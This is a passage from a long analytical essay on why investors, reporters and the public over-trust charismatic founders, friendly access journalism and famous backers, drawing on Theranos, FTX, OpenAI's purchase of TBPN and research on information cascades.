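The two situations differ in the final column. A lower bar shows up in the weakest start-ups that investors funded, but an average mixes those with strong ones that would have won funding anyway. Researchers can observe whether a start-up survived but not its chance of success, so they would need something like the investors' own scores to compare warm and flat founders who barely won funding. Hu and Ma acknowledge that their interpretation depends on assumptions about how quality is distributed within the two groups.

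Survival may also be the wrong test, since one enormous success can cover an accelerator's losses on many failures. In their early draft, Hu and Ma had too few stock market listings and acquisitions to tell whether positive pitches were linked to either. They instead tested whether positive pitches were linked to reaching the top tenth of companies by funding or employment, and found that the relationship was negative or too noisy to interpret.

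### What the students believed

To find out why positive pitches work, Hu and Ma ran an experiment with 102 business students at Yale who had taken a course in entrepreneurial finance. Each student watched 10 pitches drawn from a pool of 62. For each pitch, they decided whether to invest and estimated the company's chance of surviving three years if it raised money. The students earned course credit for picking companies that had done well and for accurate estimates.

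They too preferred positive pitches. This could be because they thought those companies would do better, or because they liked the founders and wanted to back them regardless. In the early draft, mistaken beliefs account for 82% of the bias and liking accounts for 18%. In a draft Hu and Ma revised after peer review, the split is 80% to 20%.

The 82% is easy to misread without the arithmetic behind it. For each standard deviation increase in positivity, students raised their estimate of survival by 2.0 percentage points. Among the companies in the experiment that had raised money, actual survival was 11.7 points lower for the same increase. Hu and Ma add these to get an error of 13.7 points. They multiply 0.137 by 2.208, their estimate of how strongly beliefs about survival affected the decision to invest, and get 0.302. Liking contributed another 0.067, the effect of positivity that remained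 after they adjusted for beliefs. Mistaken beliefs therefore account for 0.302 of the total 0.369, or 82%.

Most of that error comes from the students' failure to expect that positive founders would do worse. The positive pitch raised their estimates by only 2.0 points, which accounts for 0.044 (0.020 × 2.208) of their extra willingness to invest, less than the 0.067 from liking. By this count, beliefs explain about 40% of the effect of a positive pitch, and the rest of the 82% comes from that failure.

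It isn't clear that the students should have expected it. If funded warm start-ups fail more often because other investors held them to a lower standard, the 11.7-point gap reflects how those investors chose. A student who hears "if it raises money" will probably think about what the money could do for the company, not about who else got funded. The gap is also based on few companies, probably about 30, since only about half of the students' viewings were of start-ups that had raised money.

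In the experiment, an upbeat pitch made trained people somewhat more optimistic about a company's survival, and the actual outcomes showed no sign that they were right. This supports the claim that charisma causes misjudgment, but mistaken beliefs could account for well under 82% of the effect.

A minute of video is also limited evidence about founders who charm investors over months. Accelerators were choosing among many applicants for investments of $20,000 to $150,000. A fund considering a much larger sum has time to check the founder's claims, though it may not do so. And the Pitch Factor would miss charismatic people who don't sound especially warm or excited.

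### Whether charisma helps a company succeed

Investors have good reason to care about a founder's charisma even if it isn't evidence about the product. A start-up has to recruit people from secure jobs and raise money long before it makes a profit. A persuasive founder may manage both, and so make an optimistic forecast come true. Venture capitalists seem to think this way. According to Hu and Ma, a survey by Gompers and colleagues found that passion, broadly defined, was among the top three things venture capitalists looked for.

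If charisma helps companies mainly by attracting staff and capital, its benefits should appear there first. Yet the funded companies with more positive pitches employed fewer people and were less likely to raise further venture capital. These comparisons have the same weakness as the survival comparison, because if investors held positive pitches to a lower standard, the companies they funded could do worse on average even if charisma helped each one. Fanelli and colleagues found no rise in earnings in the year after a charismatic letter, but a year is a short time to turn a company around.

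Research on established companies doesn't settle the matter either. In 2009, Fanelli and colleagues called the evidence on charisma and company performance "equivocal", citing several studies, including one by Agle and colleagues (2006). One difficulty is that success makes leaders look charismatic. If researchers ask managers to rate their chief executive after three good years, they will probably find a link between charisma and performance, whichever came first.

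Boards may overvalue interpersonal skills, as accelerators seem to. Hu and Ma cite Kaplan and Sorensen (2021), who used detailed assessments of candidates for executive jobs. Candidates with stronger interpersonal skills were more likely to become chief executives, but in venture-backed companies those skills were associated with worse results afterward. Here too, boards could produce this pattern by holding likable candidates to a lower standard, even if likability itself does no harm.

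Fanelli and colleagues report that the evidence up to 2009 linked chief executives' celebrity to poorer company performance. Researchers suggested that celebrity makes executives overconfident, or that it raises expectations beyond what anyone could meet. Fanelli and colleagues cite Malmendier and Tate (2008) for the first explanation, but that study is about overconfident executives who buy other companies, so it supports only part of that explanation. Some decline would be likely anyway, because journalists tend to celebrate executives after unusually good years, and an ordinary year then looks like a failure.

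Charisma may still be reasonable evidence for some claims. Watching a founder win over a skeptical room helps an investor judge whether the founder can recruit 50 engineers, but not whether a blood test is accurate. Similarly, Bankman-Fried's successful pitch to the venture firm Sequoia showed that he could raise money without showing whether FTX could repay its customers.

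## Access journalism: how companies reward and punish coverage

Most people encounter a founder's charisma secondhand, through reporters the founder has agreed to meet. The danger of access journalism, which depends on the subject's willingness to talk, is that a founder who can choose and drop reporters has some power over what they write.

Beat reporting often overlaps with access journalism but doesn't have to. A beat reporter covers one company or industry for years, and may get most stories from court filings, customers and former employees. Such a reporter could keep publishing even if the company stopped returning calls. Sponsors and owners influence an outlet with money instead, since a sponsor can stop paying and an owner can replace the editor. A company spends almost nothing to give or withhold access, and readers rarely know which reporters the chief executive calls back.

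### Favors, silence and deterrence

James Westphal and David Deephouse's *Avoiding Bad Press* (2011) uses a large survey of relations between chief executives and journalists to study how executives use access. Westphal and Deephouse predicted that when a company discloses low earnings, its chief executive tries harder to win reporters' goodwill, and those reporters then write more positively about the company. They also predicted that if a reporter writes something negative anyway, the chief executive may limit or cut off contact, and that other reporters who hear about this become less willing to criticize the company. The data supported all of these predictions.

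Deterrence is the hardest of these effects to observe because journalists don't publish what they decide to leave out. Westphal and Deephouse developed a survey measure of whether journalists knew of other reporters who couldn't reach a particular chief executive, which lets researchers compare coverage by journalists who knew with coverage by those who didn't. The effect of friendship is more familiar. In a passage quoted by Talking Biz News, Westphal and Deephouse describe reporters on friendly terms with an executive as "more reluctant to include highly negative performance information".

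Favors seem to work on securities analysts too. Management Issues' *Keeping up appearances* describes another study by Westphal, in which executives did more personal favors for analysts the further earnings fell below forecasts. Two favors after a poor earnings report halved the chance that the analyst would downgrade the company. This effect is much larger than the one Fanelli and colleagues found for charismatic letters, although the two studies measured different things.

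Reporters who go easy on a friendly executive may have honest reasons. Acumen's *Making friends in the fourth estate*, which reports interviews with South African journalists and editors, quotes a journalist on how an executive's past conduct affects coverage of a crisis. If the executive had been straightforward over the years, the journalist said, "I will tend to believe what you tell me". If the executive had been evasive, the journalist would look for proof of a lie. This is a sensible way to use a track record, but an executive can build a good record on small matters and then rely on it to mislead reporters about a large one.

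A company can also get warmer coverage without any reporter changing their mind or softening a story. Suppose ten reporters cover a start-up. Three admire the founder, four have no strong view and three are skeptical. The founder gives interviews only to the admirers, which gives them enough new material to write four articles a year each, while the other seven reporters write one each. The admirers then produce 12 of the 19 articles, or 63%, although they make up only 30% of the reporters.

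In *Critical Reporting and Its Challenges*, an older Tow Center study of technology coverage, the journalist Rose Eveleth calls Apple and Google "masters of grooming reporters" and says they feed the reporters they like and exclude those they don't. The study also suggests that Steven Levy, who has written books and articles from inside Google, arguably kept his close relationships there because he is generally optimistic about technology. An honest optimist may write the same article as a reporter who trades praise for interviews. Research on access is also harder to interpret because executives may befriend reporters who already write warmly about them.

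Some companies go beyond silence and target individual reporters. After Sarah Lacy, the editor of PandoDaily, wrote about sexism at Uber, an Uber executive suggested paying for opposition research on journalists, according to the Tow Center. In the early 1990s, Boeing pressed the *Seattle Times* to reassign Byron Acohido, who was reporting on rudder failures in its 737 jets. The newspaper refused. Federal investigators later recommended changes to the rudder system, and Acohido won a Pulitzer Prize, as Nieman Reports' *Corporations Work Hard to Prevent Reporting* recounts. Reassigning him would have taught other reporters at the paper to avoid investigating Boeing.

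A reporter who criticizes one company's leader may lose the cooperation of other companies too. Shani and Westphal (2016), in *Persona Non Grata?*, examined how social ties among chief executives lead them to distance themselves from journalists who criticize corporate leaders. If executives respond this way, a reporter deciding whether to publish has to consider the risk of losing access across the industry.

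### Executives who vouch for one another

A reporter who distrusts a chief executive's account might ask someone else in the industry. *Helping Other CEOs Avoid Bad Press* (Westphal, Park and colleagues, 2012) examines what happens when that source is another chief executive.

In an interview, the head of a mid-sized food-processing company recalled missing analysts' forecasts in 1997. A newspaper reporter told him that the head of a large food retailer had praised his strategy and blamed the result on difficult industry conditions. A little more than a year later, the retailer missed its own forecasts, and the food-processing executive told a reporter that the industry was entirely to blame for that too. "I did feel obliged to put in a good word for him," he said.

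To find out how common this was, the researchers recruited 367 chief executives of US public companies with more than $100 million in sales. From 1999 to 2007, they answered regular questionnaires about their conversations with journalists. Around each company's earnings announcements, the researchers also surveyed chief executives of its competitors, suppliers and customers, and up to three journalists who had covered it in the past year. Just over 40% of each group replied. Three people coded the journalists' articles sentence by sentence, counting criticisms of the company's leadership or strategy and statements that blamed poor results on outside circumstances.

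On average, a chief executive spoke up for another company about three times in two years. Chief executives were 163% more likely to defend a particular peer after disappointing earnings if that peer's past support for them was one standard deviation higher, or about five more instances. A similar increase in support from other executives made them 102% more likely to defend the peer, so executives also passed favors on to people who had never helped them.

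These supportive statements seemed to affect coverage. Support from a peer reduced the negativity of a journalist's later articles more than the chief executive's own efforts did. Westphal and colleagues attribute this to the peer's apparent lack of self-interest. A reporter expects the head of a struggling company to blame the economy, but has less reason to suspect a competitor who says the same.

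The competitor may be right, though. Executives are probably more willing to blame the industry when it really is at fault, and a reporter who believes them will write a gentler and more accurate article. The researchers partly dealt with this by adjusting for what other journalists were writing about the same company at the time. But they measured the articles' negativity, not their accuracy, so the study can't show how often the favors produced misjudgments.

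The evidence on access also comes largely from executives and journalists describing their own behavior. Westphal worked on all four of these studies, so they do not independently confirm one another. The studies cover established companies that publish their earnings, so access may matter more at private start-ups.

### Money from founders and AI companies

Companies and their founders can also fund news outlets. Before FTX collapsed in November 2022, Bankman-Fried had invested in the news start-up Semafor, and his family's foundation had given grants to ProPublica and Vox. Those arrangements were public. His trading firm, Alameda Research, also lent millions of dollars to the chief executive of The Block, a cryptocurrency news site. The site's journalists learned about the loans only after the collapse, so its readers could not take them into account when judging its coverage. Outlets that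 had taken none of his money praised him too, so it is hard to blame the funding for any particular article.

Technology companies have paid publishers on a much larger scale. Google pledged $1 billion to partnerships with news publishers in 2020, and Facebook promised the same amount to journalism a few months later, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero*. In 2022 Facebook moved staff away from its news products and decided not to renew licensing agreements with publishers. The company may have had ordinary business reasons, but newsrooms that relied on the money still lost it. The Pulitzer Center points out that technology companies often concentrated their funding and training programs where regulators put the most pressure on them.

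AI companies have a further reason to pay, because they want to use publishers' articles to train their models and answer users' questions. OpenAI has such a deal with Axios, whose chief executive, Jim VandeHei, defended it in August 2026 as an ordinary sale. "If that payment feels like it's a fair transaction price, you say yes," he told the Columbia Journalism Review. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that OpenAI is buying goodwill, because a publisher paid a fair price owes the buyer nothing more. But a publisher that hopes to renew the contract still has a reason not to annoy the buyer.

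Some of the money helps readers. OpenAI supports a program at the American Journalism Project, a funder of local news, that helps small newsrooms build AI tools. According to the American Journalism Project's *The Product AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support*, one of these newsrooms, Boyle Heights Beat, used its tool to translate urgent information during the Los Angeles fires faster than it otherwise could have. A newsroom can be grateful for that help and still report critically on OpenAI, but gratitude may make critical reporting harder.

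Critics of AI companies also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for fellows, mostly early-career reporters, to work at established outlets. In late 2025 OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about a fellow's story, pointing out that one of Tarbell's funders was the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI and appeared in the story (Roush, 2025, *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*). According to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, people familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media said the fellows answer to the outlets' own editors. Semafor had briefly taken a fellow itself, but ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

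OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure, since readers would want to know that a group in the story had helped pay the author. The outlets' reply is also fair, and they would say much the same about money from OpenAI. Anyone who accepts the reply in one case should have a good reason for rejecting it in the other. In both cases, an editor who can turn down a story and could afford to lose the funding offers some protection.

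### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

On April 2, 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology and business talk show that streams live for three hours every weekday. Owning a show gives a company about as much influence over coverage as it can have, because it doesn't need to bargain over interviews.

TBPN began in October 2024 and had about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube when OpenAI bought it. Its audience was small but included many founders, investors and executives. The hosts, Jordi Hays and John Coogan, came from start-ups rather than journalism, and they celebrated companies' funding rounds by banging a giant gong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invested in Coogan's first company and had appeared on the show several times. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) quotes the media strategist Elizabeth Spiers, who said the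 hosts generally believed that most of what happened in Silicon Valley was good for society. The show was therefore already friendly when OpenAI bought it, so friendly coverage afterwards would be weak evidence that the purchase had changed it.

In a message to staff published by OpenAI (2026), Fidji Simo, then the company's chief executive of applications, argued that a company responsible for such a large technological change should help create a space for "constructive conversation" about it, and that TBPN had already built one. She promised that the hosts would choose their own guests and make their own editorial decisions, and called this independence the foundation of the show's credibility. In the same message, she placed TBPN under Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and said the team would help with OpenAI's communications and marketing outside the show.

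Altman said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI. Coogan told viewers "we don't need to run anything through anyone", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. Both men may have been sincere, and OpenAI also has a selfish reason to keep the show independent, because viewers will stop trusting the hosts if they seem to be reading out company messages. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, made a similar point to Michigan Public, though she also saw the purchase as an attempt to control the conversation among technology insiders.

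The promise covers what the hosts broadcast, but they still depend on OpenAI. The show had expected to earn $5 million from advertising in 2025 and hoped to triple that in 2026, but it planned to wind down its advertising business after the sale. A show with many advertisers can survive offending one of them. TBPN now relies on a company it covers, and its hosts' other duties include improving that company's image.

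Owners can keep more distance than this. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the *Washington Post*, but the paper hired Caroline O'Donovan to cover Amazon full time. She reported to the paper's editors, not to an Amazon executive in charge of public affairs.

Axios, which also takes OpenAI's money, asked whether OpenAI's competitors would still agree to appear on TBPN. Viewers can check by comparing the guest lists before and after April 2026. They could also take the worst news about OpenAI each month and see how long the hosts spent on it and whether they invited anyone who disagreed with the company. Viewers know who owns TBPN and can discount what they hear, whereas readers can't adjust for a friendship between a chief executive and a reporter if they don't know about it.

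### Working with a company without depending on it

Access is valuable even when the subject is dishonest. Auletta's interviews with Holmes for the *New Yorker* produced the vague answer that led to Carreyrou's investigation, and Parloff's recordings became evidence at her trial. Interviews can also get a founder to commit to a specific claim that other people can test.

An honest company may also have a good answer to an accusation, and a reporter who never asks won't hear it. Jesse Eisinger of ProPublica told Columbia Journalism Review's *Access Isn't Everything* (2026) that officials often avoid investigative reporters because they assume no good can come of replying. But when his reporters present thoroughly documented facts, the subjects often respond with context or corrections. The facts prompt these replies, so the reporters don't need to offer flattering coverage in exchange.

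*One Company, One Beat*, in Columbia Journalism Review's June 2026 issue on access, describes how several reporters who each cover a single company do their jobs. Brooks Barnes, who covers Disney for the *New York Times*, tells the company that he is writing the story and would like to hear its side, but will publish either way. He never asks whether it would like to make someone available. Disney can't stop the article by not responding, though it can still influence the article with a good answer.

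O'Donovan looked for groups of Amazon employees with specific frustrations and met them in person, because people are franker with someone they know. This was slow work, since Amazon has a history of retaliating against employees who leak. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, started in high school without any sources. Before Apple announced the iPad, he found internet domain names related to tablets and sent them to a news site.

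Reporters who stay independent of a company can suffer for it too. Edward Niedermeyer, who has written two books about Tesla, reported in 2015 that its battery-swapping program was a sham that earned the company valuable environmental credits. Tesla attacked him in a blog post, and he says abuse on social media followed. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that he had tried to maintain a relationship with the company, and that his work had not had the impact he hoped for. Years of hostility can distort a reporter's judgment as much as years of friendship.

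Narrow beats may make reporters more dependent on the companies they cover. Jessica Lessin, who founded the technology news site The Information, argues that large newsrooms assign separate reporters to companies in the same business, such as Facebook and Google, because they fear being scooped. She also complains in *Journalism's Dying Journalism Model* that some stories attributed to anonymous sources come from the company's own representatives, who want to plant a story without being identified. Readers may mistake these representatives for insiders who took a risk by talking to the press.

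The most useful question about an article is whether the reporter had sources that the company does not control. Customers found outside a store, court records and former employees usually qualify, but an outside expert may not. For example, the surgeon who praised Theranos in Parloff's article was relying on the company's own studies. A source independent of the company can still be unreliable, since a competitor's consultant or a resentful former employee may have other reasons to mislead.

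Readers can test any admiring profile by crossing out whatever came from the company, people it recommended or documents it supplied. They would cross out the claim of 200 tests in Parloff's cover story but keep Carreyrou's count of 15, because it came from a former employee whom Theranos would have preferred to keep quiet.

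## Credentials and famous backers

The surgeon who praised Theranos in *Fortune* was probably more persuasive than an ordinary satisfied customer because of his profession. This is the credential effect, the trust a claim gains from the standing of the people attached to it. Toby Stuart, a business professor at Berkeley, calls a broader version "anointment". In the definition quoted by Kirkus Reviews, anointment occurs when a highly regarded person or institution confers status on something else "explicitly or simply by association".

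A backer can offer expertise in the field, evidence of having checked the founder's claim, or social standing. Only the first two bear on whether the claim is true. A pathologist who has never seen a new blood analyzer can still say whether its maker's promises are plausible, and one who has compared its results with a hospital laboratory's can say much more. A former secretary of state who lacks the expertise and hasn't checked the device may be honest and clever, but his support mostly shows that the founder can win over people like him.

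Outsiders often assume that a prominent backer with a great reputation to lose must have asked an expert before supporting a founder. That is a sensible guess, but they can often do better by asking who the expert was.

### The Theranos board

In July 2011, Holmes was introduced to George Shultz, a former US secretary of state. Their meeting was scheduled for ten minutes but lasted two and a half hours, according to Parloff (2014), in *A singular board at Theranos*. Shultz said her "purity of motivation" had struck him, and he joined the board that month. Three years later, nearly all the other outside directors had come to the company through him. Parloff wrote that the board might be the most illustrious in US corporate history, at least for public service.

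*Theranos' board* (Reingold, 2015) describes each of the board's 12 members as of October 2015. Besides Holmes and the company's president, Sunny Balwani, they included three former cabinet secretaries (Shultz, Henry Kissinger and William Perry), former senator Sam Nunn, a retired admiral, a retired general, and the former heads of Wells Fargo and Bechtel. The other two, who had medical training, were Bill Frist, a heart-transplant surgeon who had become a senator, and William Foege, a retired epidemiologist who had run the Centers for Disease Control. Surgeons and epidemiologists rely on blood tests, but they don't usually check whether a new analyzer works.

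This may have been a reasonable board for Holmes's purposes. She told Parloff that changing American health care would take great strategists, and former officials know how governments make decisions. But outsiders could not infer much about the tests from it. Shultz had also been a director of the drug company Gilead Sciences, whose board also included a former secretary of defense and the chairman of Intel, according to Chicago Booth's *Building a Name*. Anyone who judged the two companies by their directors would have rated them about equally, but Gilead went on to sell some of the most widely used HIV drugs.

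As insiders, Theranos's directors could have demanded to see how the laboratory worked. Yet James Mattis, the retired general, testified that he and other directors were "blindsided" in 2015 to learn that the company hadn't run all its tests on its own devices, Dark Daily reports. Parloff had got the same fact wrong, partly because he couldn't see inside the company.

Avie Tevanian, an earlier director, did ask questions. He had been a close colleague of Steve Jobs at Apple, and in 2006 he joined the Theranos board and invested $1.5 million of his own money. *Theranos*, a business-school case study (Neto, 2020), describes how Tevanian grew suspicious of the revenue forecasts and asked to see the contracts behind them. Holmes told him that they were under legal review. In late 2007 the chairman suggested that he resign because Holmes felt he was asking too many questions, and he did. If a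 company drives out directors who ask questions, the famous directors who remain will disproportionately be people who didn't ask.

After the *Wall Street Journal* exposé, Theranos moved Kissinger, Shultz and others to an advisory board and created a separate four-member medical board. According to Kokalitcheva (2015), Holmes said the change made official how the company had worked for years. If so, the famous directors had been advisers all along, and outsiders had even less reason to assume they had inspected the laboratory.

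### How the names reached investors

Kissinger asked Daniel Mosley, a veteran estate lawyer, to vet Theranos. Mosley then introduced Holmes to three wealthy families among his clients. The Waltons invested $150 million, and the Cox and DeVos families invested $100 million each, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The families had good reason to trust Mosley with their estates, but he was no more qualified than Kissinger to judge whether Theranos's blood tests worked.

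They were relying on more than famous names. Lisa Peterson, who worked for the DeVos family's investment firm, testified that the firm believed major drug companies had validated the technology and that the US military was using it, according to The Almanac. If true, both would have been good evidence that competent people had checked the technology. Fortune (2021) reports that Holmes had given the drugstore chain Walgreens what she called "independent due diligence reports" from Pfizer and Schering-Plough. But the Pfizer report was a forgery that Theranos had written itself.

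When a defense lawyer pressed Peterson about the firm's research, she said "we weren't given complete information", according to The Irish Times' *Theranos trial exposes investors’ carelessness in dealing with Holmes*. This was true, but BioSpace's *Rep for Wealthy Theranos Stakeholder Describes Holmes’ Investor Courting Practice* reports that the firm had also relied on information from Holmes herself.

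Walgreens gave Theranos credibility by offering its tests in stores, since customers could reasonably assume that a national drugstore chain had tried them first. Walgreens had hired a consultant, Kevin Hunter, who asked for a simple comparison study and a visit to the laboratory. Holmes refused to let him see the laboratory. In Neto's account, Hunter warned that Holmes might be overstating what the device could do, but Walgreens executives went ahead, partly because they feared losing the deal to CVS. Hunter's doubts stayed inside the company, so customers did not know about them.

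Outsiders also have trouble seeing who refused to back a company, because it can put its supporters' names on its website but won't list the people who said no. Phyllis Gardner, a professor of medicine at Stanford, had dismissed Holmes's first invention, a patch for testing blood, as unworkable. Channing Robertson, a Stanford engineering professor, was dazzled by Holmes and joined her board as a technical adviser. MedVenture Associates and other life-science investors turned her company down, in part because she couldn't answer technical questions. If ten specialist funds examine a worthless device and each has a 30% chance of being fooled, about three will invest, and outsiders will see those three but not the ones that declined.

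### Measuring what an endorsement does

In *Interorganizational Endorsements And The Performance Of Entrepreneurial Ventures*, Stuart, Hoang and Hybels (1999) studied 301 young biotechnology companies. Those with prominent business partners went public sooner and at higher valuations. The effect was greatest where investors had little other information. Invitron was less than three years old when it went public, and the researchers' model implied that its link with Monsanto raised its market value by 91%. Cytogen had a similarly respected partner in American Cyanamid but was six years old when it went public, and the estimated gain was less than 1%.

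These figures measure what investors believed. A high share price on the first day of trading doesn't show that a drug works, so we can't tell from the study how often the partners' names misled anyone. Nicholson, Danzon and McCullough, in *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality*, likewise found that valuations rose substantially after a biotechnology company's first alliance. Investors may well have been right to pay more. A large drug company employs people who can assess the data, risks its own money, and can help a small partner get a drug through clinical trials and on to the market. An endorsement is most informative when the endorser could judge the claim, did so before signing, and would lose something by being wrong.

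Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, isolated the effect of an investor's name by analyzing an experiment on AngelList, a start-up jobs site. For two months in early 2020, a random half of users saw badges such as "Same Investor as Amazon" on companies with a top investor, while the other half saw the same listings without the badges. The badge raised the chance that a user would apply to a listing by 67%, from roughly 0.4% to 0.7%. The effect was stronger for early-stage start-ups. A badge reading "Recently Funded" made no clear difference, so users weren't just responding to any badge.

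The job seekers may have been sensible. Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues note that venture firms with good records tend to keep doing well, but also that such a firm's name may attract good employees to its companies. That would help the companies succeed even if the firm were no better than its competitors at choosing investments.

Experienced investors seem less swayed by other investors' names. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws varied the information about start-ups that 4,500 early-stage investors received in emails from AngelList. The average investor responded strongly to details of the founding team but not to the names of existing lead investors, while the least experienced investors responded to every type of information tested.

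A famous name can affect even people who examine the evidence. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent researchers the same finance paper, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known colleague at the same university. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on it, some only Inoua's, and some no name. Among the 313 reviewers whose invitations had named neither author, 23% recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name, and 65% when they saw Inoua's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more inclined to agree that the data supported the conclusions. An expert's check is therefore worth less as independent evidence if the expert knew whose work it was.

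### How a crowd can know little more than one person

A long list of investors may provide very little evidence, because famous backers attract other backers. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen even if every investor is perfectly rational.

Suppose a start-up's technology is equally likely to work or not. Investors decide in turn whether to back it. Each has private evidence, perhaps from a talk with a former employee, that is correct 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier investors did but not what they knew. An investor who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

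Suppose a start-up's technology doesn't work. The first investor has only her own evidence, so she invests if it is favorable, which happens 30% of the time. The second investor can infer her evidence from her decision. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same decision. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he flips a coin.

| First investor's evidence | Second investor's evidence | Chance | What they do |
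|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | Favorable | 9% | Both invest |
| Favorable | Unfavorable | 21% | First invests, second flips a coin |
| Unfavorable | Favorable | 21% | First declines, second flips a coin |
| Unfavorable | Unfavorable | 49% | Both decline |

Both therefore invest 19.5% of the time (9% plus half of 21%), and both decline 59.5% of the time (49% plus half of 21%). Only one invests the remaining 21% of the time.

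If the first two investors both invest, the third should too, even if her own evidence is unfavorable. Allowing for the chance that the second investor only flipped a coin, Bayes' rule still gives a 57% probability that the technology works after two investments and one piece of bad evidence. Since the third investor would invest whatever she had seen, the fourth learns nothing from her decision. He is therefore in the same position and does the same, as does everyone after him. This pattern is called an information cascade. Two initial refusals start a cascade of refusals. If the first two investors split, their decisions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

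Eventually, then, everybody invests or everybody declines. The chance that everybody backs the worthless technology is 19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%. By symmetry, the crowd is equally likely to reject a technology that works. One investor deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so seeing what 999 predecessors did makes the thousandth investor about five percentage points more accurate. If 101 investors had instead shared their evidence and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

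The exact figure depends on the assumption that undecided people flip a coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of this research, assumes instead that they follow their own evidence. The second investor's decision then always reveals what he saw, and the crowd's error rate falls to about 16%. In laboratory experiments, people trust their own evidence more often than the model predicts, so long cascades are rarer than predicted.

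Credentials can make a crowd's judgment worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in the 1992 paper that if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else copies that person. Suppose the first investor is right 71% of the time, and each of the others would be right 70% of the time if they decided alone. The others all copy her, so the whole crowd is wrong 29% of the time. This assumes that they know how well informed she is. If they mistake her social standing for knowledge and she is only guessing, the crowd will be wrong half the time.

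Theranos fits this pattern loosely. Shultz brought in other directors, including Kissinger. Kissinger brought in Mosley, who brought in three families. But people in the model ignore private evidence they already have, while these backers seem to have gathered little. Seeing others commit can remove the reason to investigate. The Baffler's *The Fabled and Enabled* quotes the journalist Nick Bilton's harsher view that Silicon Valley's founders, investors and reporters "pretend to vet one another". Some may pretend, but vetting could also fail because each believes somebody else has done it.

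A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can end it. In the model, one public report is enough to make people consult their own evidence again, even if the report is less reliable than a single investor's private evidence. A skeptical article can therefore be useful even after a hundred investors have committed money.

### Nobel prizes and AI models

AI companies' leaders have far more relevant credentials than the Theranos board did. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Dario Amodei co-wrote a well-known 2016 paper on accident risks in AI systems, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Some of the industry's critics are just as eminent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about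 the dangers of AI.

Hinton had earlier shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for related work. Hinton and Bengio think AI might cause human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed such fears as greatly exaggerated, so readers can't use the award to decide which of them to believe.

A credential gives outsiders even less information about a particular model. Hassabis's prize shows that he can lead a team to an important scientific result. Other scientists could check that result by comparing AlphaFold's predictions with protein shapes measured in laboratories. If he said that a new model had passed its safety tests, the prize would not show which tests his staff had run or how hard they had tried to make the model fail.

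A record of safety research is more relevant than a prize for other work. Someone who has studied how models behave under testing will know which reassuring results to distrust, and may have cared about the problem before there was money in it. But that research covers earlier systems and general methods, so it supports a claim such as "this kind of test often misses deception" better than "our newest model is not deceptive", which depends on results from that model.

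Unlike Theranos's famous directors, AI lab leaders often have both the expertise to judge safety results and access to them. But outsiders can't tell from those credentials whether the leaders looked at the results or are reporting everything they saw, and the leaders have a stake in the conclusion. Independent critics may have no such stake, but they often haven't seen the results.

The same questions apply to AI companies' boards. In 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies how to make AI models robust. Nakasone's experience is relevant to protecting models from theft, and Kolter's to preventing users from getting around safeguards. OpenAI also put Kolter in charge of a committee that can delay releases. Outsiders should ask what the committee examined for a particular model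 before they take comfort from his name.

### When to defer

Most people can't check technical claims themselves, so they would be foolish to ignore credentials. A patient who insisted on understanding the chemistry before accepting a blood test would do worse than one who trusted a good doctor. Professional investors rely on credentials too. In *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws conclude that investing based on the founding team is a rational strategy. Investors with expertise in a start-up's field responded to the team as strongly as others did. Bernstein told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that even if investors can judge the idea, "they aren't the ones that will execute it". This is a good reason to trust an able team to build something, though it is weaker support for a claim that the team has already built it.

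Deferring well mostly means choosing the right people to defer to. Lashinsky (2019), in *The Theranos Saga Shows Why It Pays to Be Skeptical*, warns against trusting a claim that seems too good to be true when the people repeating it are "smart but otherwise unqualified". A rich family that knew nothing about blood chemistry could have hired a clinical chemist for a few days, though it would still have been deferring to someone else's credentials.

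When qualified people disagree, as they do about the long-term dangers of AI, someone who can't judge the arguments should not be very confident in either side. If a company makes a claim about a model that no outsider has examined, there may be no independent expert to defer to.

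## Due diligence: why investors in FTX checked so little

Investors can refuse to fund a company until it shows them its records, a power that reporters and customers lack. FTX raised about $2 billion from some of the world's best-known investment firms, but few of them seem to have used that power to find out what the exchange was doing with its customers' money.

### What investors normally check

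Fu and Taylor (2024), in *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, say that due diligence serves to assess a start-up's potential and to verify its claims. An investor can do a lot of the first and little of the second, for example by estimating the size of a market without checking whether the accounts are true. A Financial Times column reprinted in The Irish Times describes a time when a bank would send its own staff to a mining company's site to confirm that the gold mine existed and was operating.

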